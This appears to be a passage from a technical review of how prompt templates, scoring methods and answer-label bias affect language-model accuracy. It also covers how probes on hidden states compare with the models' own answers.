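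On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the template. The option orders in DOVE help to explain this range, because one always puts the right answer first and another always puts it last. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with the first order and 0% with the second. The range is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy would change if a researcher changed the format without knowing the answers.

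Fixing one feature and averaging over all the others gives a better guide. Measured this way, the choice of phrasing changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points. The best labels also differed between models. OLMo did best with Greek letters, which ranked third for Mistral.

Worked examples in the prompt consistently narrowed the range of accuracies across templates, though the range still exceeded 20 points on several datasets. The model got some questions right under every template and others wrong under every template, so the format mainly affects the questions in between.

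### Small models in 2026

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that the order of a template's parts can matter more than its punctuation. They compared templates that keep the instruction next to the text with one that puts the instruction and the list of labels before the text and asks for the answer after it. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks with short inputs: sorting news items by topic and judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Accuracy was 6 to 47 points lower with the instruction-first template in all ten combinations of model and task. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on the news items, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

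The same change moved accuracy by at most about 6 points in either direction on two sets of harder reasoning questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may treat a single sentence far from its instruction as text to continue, while a long question makes its purpose clear. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, much of the lost accuracy probably came from missing answers rather than wrong ones.

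Model size did not predict stability in their sample. On the film reviews, the spread was 2.8 points for a model with 3.1 billion parameters and 50 points for one with 7.2 billion. Across ten models, the correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the dataset, and was never statistically significant. Because the sample was small and every model had fewer than 8 billion parameters, these results are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

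*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) makes stronger claims than its evidence supports. In the abstract, Alkaeed warns that small changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice and that models often break down when the sentence structure changes. The experiment used about 100 medical exam questions and tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, all of which are old or small. Alkaeed mainly measured the share of responses that were valid, the share that followed instructions, and their similarity to a reference text. The first two measures fell by about 2 to 7 points when Alkaeed changed words or sentence structure, but neither shows how often the medical answer became wrong.

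Some of the changes also affected the meaning. One of Alkaeed's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). The results are a reason to test medical systems under several phrasings, but they don't show how often current models would change a diagnosis.

A much larger test has a similar problem. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote almost 16,000 exam questions and their answer options, and gave them to 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average, while rearranging the sentences lowered them by 1.6. Newer models also did worse with synonyms, with GPT-5-mini losing 9.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 8.8. But in one example, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" becomes "Ladder of necessities". Anyone who had learned the standard term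 might hesitate over that option, so part of the loss is a reasonable response to a worse question. The drop from rearranging sentences is closer to the effect of a format change, though Kostić and colleagues changed the questions themselves, not the template around them.

### Frontier and reasoning models

The most stable results come from large reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight such models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku either asked only for the answer, told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a prescribed method, or told it to reply with just a single letter. Ku also shuffled the answer options and, in a separate test, asked every question five times with the same prompt.

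| Model | Accuracy under the three prompts | Questions that changed between right and wrong after shuffling | Questions with five identical answers, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6–98.8% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.8–98.0% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8–98.6% | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7–97.9% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 96.5–97.2% | 3.1% | 92.8% |
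| QwQ-32B | 93.2–93.3% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.6–57.9% | 29.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 61.7–63.2% | 25.0% | 44.6% |

For the six larger models, changing the prompt moved accuracy by less than 1 point. This is partly because the test was easy. A model that gets 1.2% of the questions wrong under each of two prompts can change its answer on at most 2.4% of them. The contrast with the spreads in older models is still striking, especially since the three prompts differ by far more than a colon and a space.

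Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Shuffling the options barely changed the two small models' accuracy, yet their answers switched between right and wrong on a quarter or more of the questions, with the gains and losses cancelling out. The last column suggests that the order of the options was not the main cause. Even with an unchanged prompt, these models gave the same answer five times in a row on fewer than half of the questions. A study that samples answers at random therefore needs to repeat the original prompt to distinguish ordinary variation from an effect of format.

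*CombEval* (2026) compares counting problems written in its own fixed templates with versions rewritten in natural language. Accuracy was similar for both, but DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash each solved some problems only in the template version and others only in the rewritten one. Stronger, more recent models were more consistent. Here too, random variation between runs could account for some of these differences.

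These results come from a few prompts and from models that reason before answering. Ku turned the reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy to about 95%, but did not compare the prompts again in that setting. Query–probe studies usually read the probability of the first answer token, before the model can write any reasoning, so the stability of reasoning models may not carry over to their queries.

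### How much of the change comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six datasets and scored the answers in two ways. The first, which is conventional for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. In the second, the model writes an answer and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether it matches the correct one.

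On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the effect of the template depended heavily on the scoring method. Under probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the same four open models. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced almost the same accuracies, so the result does not depend on one particular judge.

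Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two words was longer and recorded an accuracy of 4%, which rose to 70% when they put quotation marks around the words. A model that was merely confused by the missing quotation marks should still score about 50% by guessing, so GPT-3.5 probably gave many answers that the scoring script failed to recognise.

When Karmakar and Chatterjee used a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on ARC-Challenge appeared to fall from 70–90% to 10–20%. Their scoring script looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, but reasoning models, and models prompted to reason, often put it elsewhere. Changing only the script recovered most of the lost accuracy.

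Scoring may also explain why two 2026 studies found very different spreads for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. The spread was 92 points on film reviews in Karmakar and Chatterjee's test, but only 1.3 points across Ku's three prompts. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and prompts differ. Karmakar and Chatterjee also allowed longer outputs for the template that asked for reasoning, so under the other templates, a model that always reasons first may have run out of space before answering.

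Unrecognised answers can't explain the whole effect of format. Sclar and colleagues scored their LLaMA models by ranking the valid options, so every question produced a valid answer. To score 4.3% on the stereotype task, the model must usually have ranked a wrong label first, which points to a bias towards particular answers. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the output began with the right answer, spreads were larger, with medians of 12 to 28 points depending on the model. Which format does better can also depend on the scoring method. With what appears to be the same pair of formats, the model now scored 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without them, reversing the earlier order.

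Using the judge also improves the consistency of model rankings less than the headline figures suggest. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the average rank correlation was 0.15 with probability scoring and 0.90 with the judge. But the higher figure includes three commercial models that the lower one does not, and for the same four open models the correlation rose only to 0.50. Adding models that are much better or worse than the rest raises a rank correlation even if each model is as sensitive to format as before. On ARC-Challenge, the judged accuracies of the four open models were 82.6%, 83.5%, 85.9% and 90.3%, with standard deviations of about 1 point or less, so most of the ranking could hardly change.

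Hua and colleagues' human check gave more mixed results than the standard deviations. For each dataset, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The table shows how many questions had the same verdict under every template.

| Dataset | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
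| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But on GPQA-Diamond, the template changed the verdict at least once for 24 of the 50 questions. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the models always chose the most probable next token.

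Agreement across twelve templates is a strict standard. If a model had a 95% chance of getting a question right under each template, independently of the others, it would be right under all twelve only 54% of the time. The 52% is therefore compatible with a fairly low rate of change from one template to the next, but not with the idea that sensitivity disappears once a capable judge does the scoring. The tiny standard deviation on ARC-Challenge is also compatible with sensitivity to the template, because results still changed on 14% of the questions, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

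A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, Hua and colleagues scored answers with software that recognises different ways of writing the same formula, and the average rank correlation was 0.96, the same as with a judge. Rigid scoring causes trouble mainly when the format lets the model give a right answer in a form the scorer doesn't accept.

Measured confidence also depends on how answers are scored. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated calibration error with and without rescaling the probabilities to cover only the valid answer labels. Rescaling changed the error by 0.149 on average, although the models' outputs were identical. The number of answers that Liu and colleagues counted as confident therefore depends partly on their rescaling.

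Hua and colleagues make a good case that models in ordinary use are less sensitive to prompt format than probability scores imply. This matters for query–probe disagreements because Liu and colleagues' query is a probability score. If a template lowers the query's accuracy to chance while the model can still write the right answer, the query will disagree with an accurate probe on many questions. A researcher might mistake those disagreements for evidence of hidden knowledge, even though the model would have stated the answer in its own words.

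## Why prompts with the same meaning lead to different internal states

Better scoring removes some but not all of the sensitivity to format, so part of the cause must be inside the model. Two templates give the model different tokens. The answer stays the same only if later layers cancel or ignore the resulting differences, which they do imperfectly. Researchers have not agreed on one explanation, and the most mathematical one so far has serious gaps.

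### A bound on the change in probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model from a given layer onwards as a function that turns a hidden state *h* into log π(*y* | *h*), the log-probability of the answer token *y*. If one template produces *h*₀ and another *h*₁, calculus gives an approximation for small differences:

log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

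Here *g* is the gradient at *h*₀, a vector that records how fast the log-probability changes as each number in *h*₀ changes. The product on the right equals ‖*g*‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖ · cos φ, where the double bars stand for length and φ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine is never more than 1, so

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖*g*‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

For example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the distance is 20, the log-probability can change by at most 1, so the probability can change by at most a factor of 2.7. A probability of 0.30 could fall as low as 0.11 or rise as high as 0.82.

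Liu and Chu put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into twelve templates and ran them through eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between hidden states grew from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, while the gradient shrank. The bound, which is the product of this distance and the gradient, tended to rise with depth in every model. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart. An image classifier they trained for comparison pulled images of the same class together through most of its depth.

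### Does a larger bound mean a larger change?

The change in log-probability reaches the bound only if the hidden state moves exactly along the gradient. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so a random move would change the log-probability by roughly 1/64 of what the bound allows. Liu and Chu found that the bound was higher for digit tokens than for the answer letters, but the actual change in log-probability was much smaller. They also report that, within a model family, models with a higher average bound had a higher PromptSensiScore, though each family has only two or three models.

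The rise across layers is also weak evidence. The bound at every layer limits the same quantity, the change in the final log-probability. If all the bounds held, the looser ones at later layers would add no information beyond the tightest one.

They may not all hold, because the approximation is only safe for small distances. Liu and Chu justify it by saying the prompts are close in meaning, but then measure distances of 70. In their limitations section, they accept that the approximation may introduce errors and propose adding second-order terms, but they don't report how large the error is.

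The formula's error can be large. Suppose a query has two possible answer words, and the margin *m* for *yes* is 3 under one template and −3 under another. The log-probability of *yes* is log σ(*m*), and its slope at *m* = 3 is 1 − σ(3) = 0.047. For a move of 6, the formula gives a maximum change of 0.28, but the actual change is 3. The slope is close to zero when a model is confident, so the formula makes the answer look more stable than it is. A true bound would need the steepest gradient anywhere between *h*₀ and *h*₁.

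Liu and Chu also tested the role of distance directly. They ran two versions of a prompt through the model, replaced the first version's hidden state with the second's at a chosen layer, and let the remaining layers run. Before the replacement, Qwen1.5-4B's log-probabilities for the right answer on ARC-Challenge differed between the two versions by 2.49 on average, a factor of 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73 at three-quarters. All eleven models showed the same pattern.

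Much of this result follows from the experiment's design, since copying a prompt's hidden state tends to copy its answer. The swap probably covered only the last token, because swapping every token would have made the remaining computation identical and the difference zero. Later layers can still bring in differences from earlier tokens, but a later swap leaves fewer layers where this can happen. The experiment confirms that the template acts through the hidden state, but it would have needed a control that moved the state equally far in a random direction to show that distance itself matters.

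### Length and direction

Raw distances can also grow because hidden states get longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if each of *L* layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is *L*, so the length is about √*L*. To have a comparable effect, a later layer must add a larger vector, which speeds up the growth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) report in *LayerRoPE* that the growth from the input embeddings to the final layers is often several orders of magnitude.

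Two vectors of length *r* at an angle θ are *r*√(2 − 2 cos θ) apart, so if the cosine stays at 0.8 while *r* grows from 10 to 100, the distance rises from 6.3 to 63. Liu and Chu rescaled the vectors to length 1 for the image classifier, but they used the unscaled distance in their bound. A value of 70 is only possible without rescaling, because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. When they contrast a classifier that clusters with a language model that disperses, they are therefore comparing two different measures.

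This objection applies less to the bound itself. Models rescale a hidden state before they use it, so when states get longer, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion and the product changes little. Length also can't explain the whole rise from near 0, because two prompts that end in the same token start with almost the same vector at that token and separate as attention brings in different contexts.

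Comparing the directions of hidden states gives different results from comparing raw distances. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between the last hidden states of prompts with different contents stayed around 0.2 across layers in a Llama and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. For paraphrases, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones. *TokDrift* (2025) compared program code before and after rewrites that left its function unchanged. Similarity was mostly high in the middle layers and dropped at the last one, though for a few spacing changes it was low even in the middle. Models thus seem to represent inputs with the same meaning similarly in the middle layers, but less so at the end. The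 drop matters for queries because their answers come from the final layer.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, tested whether training a model to keep hidden states together makes its answers more stable. It used two models with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. An extra training objective rewarded similar hidden states at the end of the prompt for different phrasings of one question, and dissimilar ones for different questions. The gap between the two similarities was 0.61 in both models, compared with 0.21 and 0.08 when the objective acted on the answer token instead. However, the answers did not become more stable, and scores fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points. This is the best evidence against overall distance between hidden states as the main cause of sensitivity to phrasing. A query depends on one direction in the hidden state, and two states can be very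 similar overall and still differ in that direction.

### How strongly a prompt triggers the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more specific mechanism in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. Each attention step consists of several parallel units called heads. Yang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it favoured. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some heads, which we can call task heads, favoured words for the task instead of the answer. For "The capital city of Japan is", one task head favoured "cities", while other heads favoured the answer, "Tokyo". On average, 73% of the task heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or illustrated it with examples.

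Prompts that led to right answers activated more of these heads and produced larger outputs from them. When Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs from successful prompts, scaled up the result and inserted it into failing ones, the model answered some of those prompts correctly. A prompt can also activate a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the car's maker, "Dodge", because the missile example fits naming a country as well as naming a producer.

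Inserting the heads' outputs into prompts that lacked the task information recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads are only part of the mechanism. The prompts also differed by more than a separator such as a colon or a line break. Changing only the separator might weaken the same heads, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

### Combinations of words

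Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for the source of sensitivity in the way a model combines the words of a question. An interaction is the effect that a set of words has only when all of them are present. To measure it, they mask some of the words and record the model's score for the right answer, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The interaction of a set *S* is

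*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*S*′|) · *v*(*S*′),

where the sum runs over every subset *S*′ of *S*, and *v*(*S*′) is the score when only the words in *S*′ are visible. Here are invented scores for two words in "Is Sting a police officer?"

| Visible words | Score for the right answer, *no* |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.0 |
| "Sting" | 0.2 |
| "police" | 0.1 |
| both | −2.0 |

The interaction is −2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.0 = −2.3. Each word has little effect alone, but together they push the model towards *yes*, perhaps because of the band's name.

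All the interactions always add up to the model's score, but this is true of any function, even one that returns random numbers. It therefore doesn't guarantee that interactions reflect the model's reasoning, although Qin and colleagues cite it as a guarantee. Their better argument is that the largest 3 to 5% of interactions were enough to approximate the model's scores on all the masked versions of a question.

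In one example, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Such changes were common even when the answer stayed the same. In the plotted cases from Qin and colleagues where it did, 60 to 80% of the important interactions reversed sign or at least doubled or halved. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the template did not affect the model's internal processing.

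The sensitivity score divides the change in each important interaction by the mean of its absolute values before and after the change, then averages the results. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction changes sign. Across 50 open models and five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators, the score ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An interaction that grew to 4.5 times its original size would score about 1.27, so even the most stable model changed substantially.

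Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were almost always more stable than their base versions.
- Within a model series, larger models were more stable.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were more stable than mixture-of-experts models, which use a selection. This remained true when the number of active parameters was similar.
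- Worked examples in the prompt helped, and the first one usually helped most.

All four reduced sensitivity but did not eliminate it, which fits the output experiments by Sclar and colleagues. The improvement came mainly from interactions among few words, which were already the most stable. Qin and colleagues infer that models struggle to learn stable combinations of many words.

Part of that contrast may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction of two words combines four scores, while one of nine words combines 512. If the template shifted each score independently at random, the interaction would typically shift by twice as much as a single score for two words, and by about 23 times as much for nine. Interactions of many words would then look less stable even if the model handled them just as well.

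### Why training leaves sensitivity in place

Liu and Chu suggest that models learn each phrasing separately, so they may fit some phrasings better than others. One remedy is to train on many phrasings of the same question. Sadrieh trained models on 48 datasets, with several human-written templates for each, and tested them on 11 others. Adding templates raised scores and made answers more stable, but each additional template tended to help less.

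To find out why the remedy is incomplete, Sadrieh compared the templates' training gradients. A gradient has one number per model parameter, which determines whether training raises or lowers that parameter and by how much. In Llama3.2-1B, the gradients for different templates had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients for at least two templates had opposite signs. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, lost about a fifth of their length. The gradients conflicted most in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

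The 57% conflict rate is well below what chance would produce. If five templates, about the average number per dataset, pushed each parameter up or down at random, 94% of the parameters would show a conflict. With random gradients that have a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 67%. The lost length also follows from the cosine, since the average of five equally long vectors with a pairwise cosine of 0.54 has √((1 + 4 × 0.54) / 5), or 80%, of their length. All these figures reflect templates that agree on part of each update and disagree on the rest. Averaging keeps the shared part and largely cancels corrections that only one template needs.

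To handle disagreement between templates, Sadrieh's merging method computes a separate gradient for each template and sets the smallest 20% of the values to zero. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the gradients in that direction. If four templates push a parameter by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5, the ordinary average is 0.075, while the average without the negative value is 0.27.

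In the two small models, where training could adjust every parameter, merging roughly halved the variance of a question's score across templates, to about 0.06. That is about the variance for a question the model gets right under 94% of the templates. Merging had no such advantage in two models with 8 billion parameters, although the gradients conflicted just as much in the one where Sadrieh measured them. Sadrieh trained these larger models with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of the original parameters, and suspects that merging doesn't suit such updates. The results support gradient conflict as one cause of instability in small models, but its role in larger ones remains unclear.

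More stable answers are not always better. Sadrieh inspected six difficult examples. In four of them, the merged model gave the same answer under every template, and in one of those four the answer was always wrong. The variance measure leaves out questions that a model never gets right, so the result improves when a question goes from sometimes right to always wrong. The gap between the best and worst whole templates also remained large across all the training methods, at 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

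### Template, question or combination

Liu and Chu used a regression to estimate how much of the variation in the answer token's logit comes from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. The way the twelve templates end may partly explain this. Four end with "Answer:", three with an instruction to reply with a letter, and five with the text of the last option, after which a letter is a less natural next token. A template can therefore raise or lower the logits of all the letters together without changing the margins between them. As they describe it, the regression also had no term for the interaction between template and question.

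The combination of question and template matters a good deal. For each question, Sadrieh took the difference between its best and worst scores across templates, then averaged these differences over all questions. Sadrieh compared this figure with the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores. If the first figure is 50 points and the second is 23, then 1 − 23/50, or 54%, of the average per-question range does not come from some templates being better overall. This percentage is calculated from ranges, so it is not a share of variance. Sadrieh's average was 54%, and model averages ranged from 41% to 66%.

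*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) provides separate evidence that some questions are more sensitive to presentation than others. A classifier trained on hidden states from a middle layer predicted which physics questions would be sensitive before the model answered them. Its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt, and it only fell to 0.74 after correcting for question difficulty.

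But the combined effect can be high even when templates affect every question in the same way, by changing the model's general preference for *yes* or *no*. Take the four questions about Sting from earlier, two with the right answer *yes* and two with *no*. If the model answers *yes* to all of them with one template and *no* to all of them with another, it scores 50% both times, but every answer switches between right and wrong. Sadrieh's measure would be 100%.

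Some of Sadrieh's results fit this explanation. The figure was between 51% and 93% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It averaged only 15% on HellaSwag, where the answers are different sentences each time, so the model has no fixed word to favour. CommitmentBank is an exception, at 15 to 52%, because it also has a fixed set of answers. Sadrieh did not separate a preference for one answer from effects specific to each question, which would require the direction of the errors as well as the scores.

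## How formatting shifts a model's bias towards one answer

A template can change many answers at once by making *yes* more likely for every question. Researchers have studied such biases since at least 2021, mostly to improve accuracy. Villuri and colleagues instead measured how much of the gap between queries and probes such a bias can explain. For a small model that answered YES to every question, the bias explained most of the gap. It explained less on a second task, and some templates caused other kinds of errors.

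### Early research on answer bias

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt. When a model with 2.7 billion parameters labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, reordering four examples changed its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured answers that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, and words common in ordinary text. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the sentences negative.

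These biases mostly moved all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives, while a cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the input sentence with "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" expresses no sentiment. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by the probability that answer gets for "N/A". With two answers, this moves the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%, which is equivalent to subtracting ln(0.618 / 0.382), or 0.48, from every margin.

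When a query scores the text of each option, errors can also arise because different wordings of one answer split its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water. "Bathtub", which is not an option, takes probability from the only sensible option, "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can win. The paper corrects for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic phrase, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004, the ratios are 100 and 10, so "whirlpool bath" wins. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on one set of commonsense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 53.5%.

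*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the answer if the probability on all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, because adding all of it to the runner-up would not change the winner. With *yes* at 0.60 and *no* at 0.30, the other strings have only 0.10, which is less than the gap of 0.30, so *yes* would still win. In the earlier example about Sting, *yes* had 0.22 and *no* had 0.03. The other strings had 0.75, much more than the gap of 0.19, so the competition could have decided that answer.

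Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on questions with lettered options. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on a broad exam benchmark, but 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. To find out whether models prefer a letter or a place in the list, the researchers compared GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D. The standard deviation across the four letters was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when they shuffled the letters and 1.0 when they removed them, so they concluded that the letters are the main cause of the bias. However, removing the letters also changed how they scored the answers, and some other models still clearly preferred certain positions.

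The correction treats a letter's score as the sum of a bias for the letter and the evidence for the option beside it. Asking the question again with the options in a different order separates the two. Suppose A outscores B by 1.8 in one order and by 0.6 after the options are swapped. The bias towards A is the average, 1.2. The evidence is half the difference, 0.6, in favour of the option that was A in the first order. Although A scores higher both times, the change in the margin shows which option the evidence favours.

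### A model that answers YES 1,200 times

Villuri and colleagues applied the same idea to the comparison with probes. They used 600 short arguments built from 30 logical structures with 20 topics each. The model reads the premises and a conclusion, and must say in one word whether the conclusion follows. Each argument appears once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differs by a single edit, usually a negation. This gives 1,200 items, half with the correct answer YES and half with NO.

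Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of them. It also answered YES to 503 further invalid conclusions that Villuri and colleagues generated with fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two answer words in the instruction changed nothing. Negating the question reversed every right answer, and the model then answered NO 40 times. But 32 of those answers were for invalid conclusions, where the right answer was now YES, and accuracy fell to 38%. These figures are consistent with a sample of 200 items. The model seems to have reacted to the invalid conclusions but largely not to the negation.

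The model's answers to the original question didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but its margin for YES over NO did, with an AUC of 0.887. A probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 0.964, so it was only 0.077 better than the margin on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. The difference in accuracy was much larger, at 89.8% for the probe and 50.0% for the model's answers, and on its own would look like strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

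### How an offset hides a good ranking

Geometrically, the margin *u*·*h* from the first section is a projection. It measures how far the final hidden state *h* lies along *u*, the direction set by the two answer words, and ignores everything else in the state. If *h̄* is the average hidden state over all questions in a template, we can split the margin into two parts:

*m* = *u*·*h̄* + *u*·(*h* − *h̄*).

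The first part, the average margin, is the same for every question. The second part differs between questions and alone determines the AUC. Suppose *u* is (0.5, −1) and two questions have hidden states (4.4, −1.2) and (3.6, −0.8). Their margins are 3.4 and 2.6, so both answers are YES. If a new template adds (−5, 0.5) to both states, the margins become 0.4 and −0.4. The order is the same, but the second answer is now NO. A real template will rarely move every state by exactly the same amount, and it may also change *u* by using different answer words.

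The threshold offset is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. For Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6, so even an unusually low margin was far above zero. Villuri and colleagues estimated from the data that the best cut-off was a margin of about 2.93. If that is close to the average, the standard deviation was about 0.64 and a typical YES had a two-word probability of 95%. Nearly all the wrong answers would therefore count as confident in Liu and colleagues' taxonomy.

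*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses signal-detection theory to describe the same distinction. Sensitivity is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread within each class. The criterion is the cut-off score. Villuri and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 1.72 for Qwen3-0.6B's margin. The table shows what this sensitivity implies at different offsets, assuming the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width.

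| Threshold offset, in standard deviations | Share of YES answers | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 81% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 76% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 83% | 65% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 98% | 52% | 0.89 |
| 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 0.89 |

The calculated AUC matches the measured 0.887, and the top row is close to the model's accuracy after correction. This simple description therefore fits Qwen3-0.6B well.

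Villuri and colleagues use the margin to tell apart three possible reasons why a model's answers are no better than chance.

| | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | moving the threshold |
| Concealment | near 0.5 | high | reading the hidden states |
| Absence | low | low | nothing that reads the same states |

Miscalibration means that the margin ranks the items well but has a large offset. Concealment means that the information is in the hidden state but not along the direction that the model uses to choose between the two words. The term does not imply intent. Absence means that a linear probe recovers no additional information, though a more flexible probe might.

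Real models can combine these cases. Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated, but the probe's somewhat higher AUC counts as a small amount of concealment. The model's own direction separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as well as the probe's direction did. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the two directions separated them equally well.

### What changes with the template

Villuri and colleagues varied the prompt for five models from three families to test whether the offset explains sensitivity to format in general. They combined three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders, for 24 templates per model and 120 configurations in total. The labels were words with a relevant meaning in 90 configurations and arbitrary symbols in the other 30.

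Across the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew in either direction (rank correlation −0.93). Depending on the wording, the same model could answer YES to everything or NO to everything. The ranking of the items changed much less. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy varied from 87% to 92% across 18 templates, while the margin's AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. Across the models, the range of accuracies was two to eight times the range of AUCs.

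Arithmetic explains some of this. With an offset above 2, accuracy on a balanced dataset must be close to 50% however good the ranking is, so a strong correlation is unsurprising once some offsets are that large. AUC also changes less than accuracy near its maximum. Under the bell-curve assumption, Phi's AUC range of 1.4 points corresponds to about 2.2 points of achievable accuracy, so the contrast is smaller than it looks from the raw figures.

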